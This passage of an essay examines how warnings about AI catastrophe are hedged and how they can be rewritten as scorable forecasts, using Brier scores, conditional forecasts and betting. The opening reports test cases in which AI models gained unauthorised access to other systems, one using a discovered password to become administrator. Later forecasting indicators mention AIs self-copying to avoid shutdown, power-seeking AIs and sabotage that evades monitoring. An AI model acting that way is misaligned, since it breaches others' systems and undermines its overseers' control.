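Anthropic's wording fits these rulings well because it covers both past and future, saying that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". According to Mills, Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests, and that in one case a model had used a password it discovered to gain administrator access. Readers learn what has gone wrong so far, but not how likely anything worse is.

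The State of AI argues that Anthropic used to have unusually little to lose by discussing existential risk, because warning about it set the company apart from its rivals, and that a prospectus changed this by making the company legally liable for what it says. This is true of the decision to mention the danger at all, but liability also gives the company a reason to use the vaguest wording that still counts as a warning. Lawyers may have chosen "could" for this reason or out of habit, since almost every prospectus uses it.

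The law also restricts what a company can say in the months before it sells shares, to stop it from promoting them early. Anthropic announced its plans in June under an SEC rule that allows little more than the bare facts, and the notice contains no forecasts. The company still spoke publicly about AI risk. In September, Amodei published an essay about slowing AI development, and he gave interviews about it.

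### What researchers risk

People may question whether a researcher who gives an alarming opinion is qualified to hold it. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) quotes the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who told Coxon he was surprised that Coxon could reach "such a definitive conclusion after six weeks on the job". Coxon had spent three years at the two companies, though only the last few months at Anthropic, and had worked on training models rather than on safety. Hubinger had relevant expertise, but Gold objected that nobody can be an expert on the probability of extinction. A researcher can avoid both complaints by saying only that the risk is "serious".

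Researchers can have financial reasons to overstate or understate AI risk. Employees who hold shares in an AI company would probably lose money if governments halted its work, so a warning from them goes against at least one of their interests. But they may gain if the warning makes the technology sound valuable. Researchers outside the companies often depend on grants from funders who worry about AI and may be less willing to pay for work that finds little to worry about. Some of Coxon's critics claimed to have found links between his supporters and fellowships in safety advocacy. paddo considers these claims thin, although nobody has answered them. Even a proven link would show only that someone had a reason to exaggerate.

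Researchers may also fear being accused of raising a false alarm. If Hubinger's figure were exactly 10% and the risk were the same every year, there would be a 95% chance of getting through the first five years safely. A listener who starts out undecided between his 10% and a sceptic's 0.1% should therefore lower her confidence in his figure only from 50% to about 49% after five safe years. But many people would probably remember a failed prediction, especially if they had forgotten the words "within the next decade". A researcher who says that AI "could" kill everyone avoids this problem because the statement sets no date.

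The record so far gives less reason for this fear than one might expect. Lichtenberg counts at least four notable warnings between 2023 and the summer of 2026, from people who resigned or signed open letters. None had come true by the time Coxon posted, yet his audience was by far the largest. Perhaps people hadn't taken the earlier warnings seriously enough to be disappointed, or had since seen AI systems do more alarming things.

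Employers' rules on speech can discourage researchers more directly. Marks said he wasn't speaking for Anthropic. Carlsmith (2025), who was about to join the company, wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he had shared the post with its communications staff before publishing but was speaking only for himself. He didn't say whether they had asked for changes. A researcher who expects such a review may soften their wording beforehand.

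Confidentiality may also lead researchers to avoid numbers. A researcher who gives a number can expect people to ask for her reasons, and if she works at a company, her best reasons may be test results that she isn't allowed to share. If she isn't sure what her employer lets her disclose, she may prefer a vague phrase that nobody will ask her to justify.

### Critics and sceptics

People who dismiss warnings about AI can protect themselves in the same way. The computer scientist Cal Newport responded to Hubinger in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He called the rhetoric "deranged", blamed a Silicon Valley ideology that treats superintelligence as a god, and accused the companies of bragging about the danger. He also made claims about the future without giving a probability or date for any of them.

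Newport doesn't believe that agents built on large language models can, "on their own", become superintelligent and create existential risk. If such a system later became superintelligent with the help of a new component, he could say that it hadn't done so on its own. He also predicts that unrestricted models with powerful tools will "inevitably create issues". Almost any accident would make this bold-sounding prediction true, and by his own account some had already occurred.

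Newport argues that Anthropic and OpenAI could stop work on long-running, unsupervised agents with "essentially zero impact on their projected revenue". According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors nearly the opposite about a closely related project, saying that its core plan is to use AI to improve AI and that it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Anthropic could be wrong about its business, but Newport would have to explain why.

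Milder criticism can be equally hard to test. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall reports that security experts think the incidents recorded so far call for tighter oversight rather than panic. This advice is reasonable whether the chance of extinction is 0.01% or 10%, so a reader can't tell from it which figure the experts believe. Lennard's complaint that talk of extinction is a distraction has the same weakness.

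It is harder to document who rewards sceptics, because reporters have looked much more closely at the motives of people who give warnings. Polls show that a large audience dislikes the AI industry. Lichtenberg cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 64% of respondents disagreed that building data centres rapidly was a good thing, and other surveys in which more than 70% opposed a data centre in their area. A critic who accuses AI companies of hype is therefore telling many people something they are already inclined to believe.

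Other sceptics have their own business interests. Gold says on his website that he builds infrastructure for AI, and such work could suffer if frightened voters demanded a pause. That is a weak reason to suspect him, just as Anthropic's share sale is a weak reason to suspect Hubinger. Gold may simply dislike numbers that no one can check. If a business interest were enough to discredit an opinion, readers would have to ignore nearly everyone who knows much about AI.

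### Costly numbers and popular alarm

Some people have spoken plainly about AI risk despite the personal consequences. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Hubinger gave his estimate while still working at Anthropic, and strangers called his views irresponsible and deranged. Press accounts don't mention any punishment by his employer. His chief executive largely agreed with Coxon a few days later, which suggests that giving the estimate hurt Hubinger less inside the company than outside it.

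Coxon is a less clear example. He gave up his unvested shares, the largest documented loss, but never stated a probability. His case shows that someone can be sincere enough to lose money over a warning and still word it too vaguely to be scored. Vagueness alone is therefore poor evidence that a speaker is protecting himself.

Raising the alarm about AI can also bring rewards. In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superhuman AI that became an instant bestseller. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) recall in an anniversary post of the same title that a congressman held the book up in the House of Representatives and that its admirers ranged from Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon. This attention doesn't show that Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the book for fame, since they had reason to want as many readers as possible if they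 believed its title.

The success of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* shows that hedging isn't the only way to avoid being proved wrong. The title has no "could" or "may" in it, and amounts to a forecast close to 100%. But it sets a condition and no deadline, so a year in which nobody builds such an AI is not evidence for or against the claim. On the book's anniversary, Yudkowsky and his co-author gave away a thousand electronic copies "in celebration of still being alive".

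## Turning AI warnings into claims that can be scored

A researcher may decide to accept these drawbacks and give a warning that people can hold her to. Suppose she has already written that "advanced AI poses a non-trivial risk of catastrophe". No outcome could contradict her, because she hasn't defined "advanced" or "catastrophe", set a deadline, or said how large a risk must be to count as non-trivial.

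### One warning, rewritten

She can borrow a definition of "catastrophe" from the Forecasting Research Institute, a research group whose members include Tetlock. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe, for its survey, as the death within five years of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. Population figures would settle the number of deaths, but people might still argue about the cause, for instance if terrorists used an AI system to design a virus. In such cases, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) counts deaths that would have been extremely unlikely without the substantial involvement of AI in the year before.

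The phrase "advanced AI" makes the warning conditional on how capable AI becomes. The institute's survey described a "rapid" scenario in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The median expert gave a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 if that scenario occurred. Suppose the researcher agrees with that estimate.

| Part | Original | Rewritten |
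|---|---|---|
| Event | "Catastrophe" | More than 10% of people die within five years, which would have been extremely unlikely without AI |
| Deadline | None | 31 December 2050 |
| Probability | "Non-trivial" | 5% |
| Range | None | She is about 90% sure that her estimate will be between 0.5% and 12% in January 2036 |
| Condition | "Advanced" | A named panel judges that AI matched or surpassed the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by the end of 2030 |

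She can add a second forecast for slower progress. For example, the median expert gave a 1% chance if AI was still only a capable assistant in 2030. She can add a third forecast for anything in between.

The range depends on what she expects to learn by 2036. She names four events that would change her mind and asks how likely each would be if a catastrophe were coming and if it were not. The first two resemble questions the institute has used. The other two, and all the percentages, are invented.

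| Event by the end of 2035 | Chance if a catastrophe is coming | Chance if not | Her estimate if the event happens | Her estimate if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 60% | 30% | 9.5% | 2.9% |
| A developer spends over $5 million disabling an AI that was seeking power | 60% | 20% | 13.6% | 2.6% |
| Outside tests show that every leading company's monitoring catches 99% of planted sabotage | 10% | 30% | 1.7% | 6.3% |
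| The US and China sign a treaty that limits AI training and allows inspections | 10% | 20% | 2.6% | 5.6% |

Bayes' rule gives the last two columns. If a developer has to disable a power-seeking AI, her estimate becomes

(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.03 / 0.22 ≈ 13.6%

If no developer has to, it becomes

(0.05 × 0.4) / (0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.8) = 0.02 / 0.78 ≈ 2.6%

The denominators are her probabilities that the event will happen (22%) and that it won't (78%). The average of the two new estimates, weighted by these probabilities, is 5%, as it must be if her figures are consistent.

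She gets her range by working through all sixteen combinations of the four events. If both bad events happen and neither good one does, her estimate rises to about 31%. In the opposite case it falls to about 0.25%. Her estimate falls in about two thirds of cases, because a few large rises balance many small falls. A lower estimate in 2036 may therefore be what she expected, even if a critic accuses her of backing down.

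These combined figures are valid only if the events are independent once she knows whether a catastrophe is coming. That is doubtful because a power-seeking AI might also cause the fatal accident, and she would then count much the same evidence twice.

A newsworthy event doesn't necessarily belong in the table. If the US government blocked the release of an AI model, that might mean that the model was dangerous or that officials were handling the danger well. Someone who thinks the event is equally likely whether or not a catastrophe is coming shouldn't change her estimate of the risk because of it.

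### What earlier events can settle

In January 2036 a scorer can calculate a Brier score for each of the researcher's four events. Critics can also check whether she changed her estimate as she said she would. But nobody can check her claim that a power-seeking AI is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming, because that would take many histories with catastrophes and many without.

To find useful indicators, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, then turned their suggestions into 75 forecasting questions. They rated each indicator by how much of a forecaster's uncertainty about human extinction the answer would remove on average. By the same measure, the power-seeking event would remove about 9% of the invented researcher's uncertainty about catastrophe. The best real indicator, an AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response,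 would remove 6.3% for superforecasters. None of the ten popular questions they tested from forecasting sites would remove more than 0.3%. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

The figures are so low partly because a likely event can't raise a forecaster's estimate of the risk by a large factor. If she gives an indicator a 50% chance, seeing it can at most double her estimate. An indicator that would multiply her estimate by twenty must have a chance of 5% or less, so she will probably never see it.

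The same event can also affect two people's estimates very differently. The superforecasters in the study initially put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.25% on average, and the experts put it at 16.8%. The table shows how many times higher each group's estimate would be, on average, after three of the events.

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI systems shut many people out of banking, voting, travel, housing or the internet | 13.4 | 1.9 |
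| By 2050, a developer has to disable a power-seeking AI at a cost of over $5 million | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| By 2070, investment in AI is high but measures of safety are low | 1.3 | 4.2 |

The first event would bring the superforecasters' average to about 3% and the experts' to about 32%, much closer in relative terms but still far from agreement. With only eight superforecasters, and four to six experts answering each question, one unusual answer could move these averages a lot.

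An earlier project tested whether such events could end the disagreement. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks in 2023 reading, arguing and looking for events that would change their minds. The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. One of their best questions was whether an organisation such as METR would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to one of the top questions to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. Legislators will therefore probably not learn in the next few years which side is right.

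### Forecasts with conditions

The institute's survey also shows what a conditional forecast can do. The median expert gave these chances of an AI catastrophe:

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

People who expect slow progress and those who expect rapid progress can both use this table without settling their disagreement. The table also shows how much of the danger the experts attribute to speed. But at most one of the rows will apply, so the other can't be scored.

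The experts estimated the risk in worlds where AI progress is slow for whatever reason, so the table doesn't show that slowing AI down would cut the risk by a factor of five. Progress might be slow because governments regulate AI strictly, and the regulations could also reduce the danger in other ways. Or it might be slow because of a war that makes companies careless. A government considering a slowdown would need to know what happens if it causes the slowdown itself.

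Someone must also decide whether the condition came true. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its forecasters what share of the panel would say at the end of 2030 that "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" best described AI progress. It first presented the answers as the probability of each scenario, but a forecaster could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. The institute revised its report and *Introducing LEAP* after critics explained the mistake.

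### Scoring forecasters against one another

Some questions won't resolve in time to be useful. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) includes one, scheduled to resolve in June 2101, about how many people an AI catastrophe would kill. Researchers can avoid the wait with reciprocal scoring, which scores each forecaster on how well she predicts another group's median answer.

Suppose one group of careful forecasters has to predict the median estimate of a second group without talking to them. A forecaster in the first group knows that the second group has similar evidence and is also trying to guess what careful people will conclude. Her best guide is usually the evidence, so she has a reason to study it. The researchers can score her prediction within days.

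But the method rewards agreement even when the whole group is wrong. If a forecaster believes the risk is 20% but expects the other group's median to be 2%, she does best to answer 2%, so the one person who has noticed something important gains nothing by reporting it.

The best answer also depends on which group a forecaster is scored against. In the 2023 project, it would have been 20% for a forecaster scored against the worried group and 0.12% for one scored against the sceptics. Reciprocal scoring can measure how well people understand one another's views and penalise careless answers, but it can't determine which group is right about extinction.

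### What the 2022 forecasters got wrong

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered 169 superforecasters and experts between June and October 2022 to forecast dangers including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Narayanan and Kapoor cited its median estimates of the probability of extinction from AI, which were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left alive.

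By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had resolved. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well on them overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. But both groups underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters did worse than the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities both groups had assigned to the results that language models later achieved on three tests.

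| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The experts gave each result two to three and a half times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the three results were independent, together they would favour the experts by about 17 to 1. But models probably improved on all three tests for much the same reasons, so the results are closer to evidence from a single test, which would favour the experts by only 2 or 3 to 1.

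### The record in late 2026

The institute now repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the source of the catastrophe estimates above. Repeated questions let readers see whether people change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* explains that the panel's eighth survey was the first to repeat an earlier question, which was about AI's effect on society by 2040.

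One of the panel's questions shows why exact rules matter. In a survey that ended on 10 June 2026, the median expert and superforecaster gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from accessing two of Anthropic's models. The institute did not count this order because the models were already public. Someone who had said only that governments "may well step in" could have claimed it as a success.

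In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and serves on the institute's panel, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Readers would have done well to assume that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

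| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the mathematics test FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

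Todd gave the mathematical breakthrough a 7% chance by the end of 2027, which earns him a Brier score of 0.86, close to the worst possible. Two of his five formal forecasts missed his stated intervals, both because he expected too little. He also correctly predicted little effect on employment or economic output by now, which enthusiasts often get wrong.

His review is more informative than most because he included his own failures. But many of the forecasts depended on whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue. Someone could have beaten nearly everyone on several questions just by guessing that it would, so counting the questions overstates how much skill they tested.

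Other public records seem to point the opposite way. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions and counted only one as correct, the prediction that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The four failures included Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. This doesn't contradict Todd, because the ledger collects the most publicized predictions, which tend to come from the people he found too optimistic, and counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss.

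A record's value also depends on how its entries are chosen. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), which goes back to the 1950s, lists only predictions that have failed or are still open. A forecaster who had been right 99 times and wrong once would appear there only for her mistake. A fair record would include either every prediction a person made over some period or a sample chosen before anyone knew the outcomes.

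### Forecasts that keep moving

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI development over the next few years. They wrote it partly because they found claims about the future "frustratingly vague". Readers can easily mistake a scenario for a forecast, and they later had to explain that they thought 2027 was the most likely single year for human-level AI, but that their median dates were later.

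Their figures still allowed a kind of scoring. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that the quantities they had forecast were changing at about 65% of the predicted speed. By July they put it at about 75%. The scenario was therefore only a little too fast, though many readers had thought it wildly aggressive.

On 10 November the same group, the AI Futures Project, revised its forecasts sharply. By its definition, a "superhuman AI researcher" exists once a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member, had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), every author expected it to happen in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.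 They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. From this, the group calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large below 4%. The group treated this as evidence that the model was wrong, which it could hardly have done if the model had predicted only "some acceleration". But METR's range ran from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, so the revision relies heavily on one uncertain estimate.

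Parts of the new forecast will still be hard to score. No company is likely to announce that it would rather dismiss all its human researchers, and people may disagree about what counts as a substantial slowdown. The 35–65% range also allows very different scores. If AI surpasses top experts before 2028, a forecast of 65% would get a Brier score of 0.12 and one of 35% would get 0.42, and if it doesn't, the scores would be reversed. Each author could avoid these problems by stating one probability and naming the people who will judge the outcome.

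Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has made a forecast that needs less rewording before it can be scored. In November 2026 he put the chance of "Minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) before 2028 at 65%, a figure he called provisional. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* explains that Legg means an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most humans typically perform. He had earlier put the chance at 50%. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved* traces his even odds on AGI by 2028 to a 2011 blog post.

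Legg's forecast gives a probability and a deadline, but the event needs a more precise definition. People already disagree about whether an existing model qualifies as AGI. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, for example, one writer disputes a claim that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 basically met OpenAI's definition. Legg could settle such arguments in advance by publishing a list of, say, 200 everyday cognitive tasks. The forecast would count as correct if, by 31 December 2027, independent judges found that one agent did at least 190 of them as well as a typical adult. The exact date matters because "by 2028" could mean the beginning or end of that year. Under these terms, he would score 0.12 if an agent passed and 0.42 if none did.

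### Betting on catastrophe

A bet gives both sides a reason to agree on exact terms, and a forecaster who risks money may think harder. Betting works well for Legg's claim but badly for predictions of catastrophe, because anyone who wins such a bet may be dead or have no use for money.

The usual solution is for the sceptic to pay first. Suppose he gives $100 to the person warning of catastrophe at the end of 2026, and she repays him with interest in January 2051 if no catastrophe has happened. At 4% a year, $100 grows to $256. If she puts the risk at 5%, she should be willing to repay up to about $270. If he puts it at 0.1%, he should accept anything above $257. Their risk estimates differ fiftyfold, but these limits differ by only $13 after 24 years, and raising the interest rate by a quarter of a point would change the repayment by more than that. The terms they accept would therefore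 depend more on the investment returns they expect than on their views about AI.

People therefore tend to bet on events that will be settled sooner, but these events may have little to do with the danger. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor have bet on whether a computer will pass a version of the Turing test by 2029. McCaslin and colleagues found that the bet's outcome would remove only about 0.3% of superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction.

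### Does accuracy about progress carry over?

A sceptic can accept all of Todd's results and still deny that they are evidence about catastrophe. To predict catastrophe, a forecaster must judge what goals powerful AI systems will have, whether companies can control those systems and how governments will respond, whereas predicting test scores requires her to extend a trend.

The 2023 project is good evidence for this objection. The worried group and the sceptics gave almost the same chance, 88% and 90%, that AI would exceed human performance in nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, but their estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 150. If both groups turn out to be right about when such AI arrives, that wouldn't show which estimate of the danger is more accurate.

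The panel's conditional forecasts give a rough idea of how much accuracy about progress should matter. Suppose a forecaster accepts the experts' 1% and 5% for a catastrophe by 2050 and, to keep things simple, ignores anything between slow and rapid progress. If she gives rapid progress a 10% chance, her overall estimate is

0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.4%

If recent events persuade her that she underestimated AI progress, and she raises that chance to 50%, her estimate of the risk roughly doubles, to 3%. She has no reason to adopt the worried group's 20%, because the rest of their disagreement is about what happens after powerful AI arrives.

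Sceptics whose low risk estimates rest partly on slow change should revise them further if AI keeps advancing faster than expected. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the sceptics gave a median answer of 2450, while the worried group gave 2045.

Skill at predicting technology can fail to transfer to predicting politics. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviewed *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, and found that its technical predictions, such as the move from chatbots to agents, mostly came true, but most of its predictions about politics and culture did not. Whether AI causes a catastrophe will depend partly on politics, so a person who predicted the technology well may be no better than others at predicting a catastrophe.

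EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about a million resolved questions across many subjects, in which collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened. But the researchers found systematic bias in some of the most consequential areas, where a government would most want to rely on the forecasts.

Questions about harm would test forecasters more directly than questions about test scores. In the panel's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave it 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. The outcome will provide some evidence about the public's judgment, but it will barely help anyone choose between the experts and the superforecasters, because their answers were so similar.
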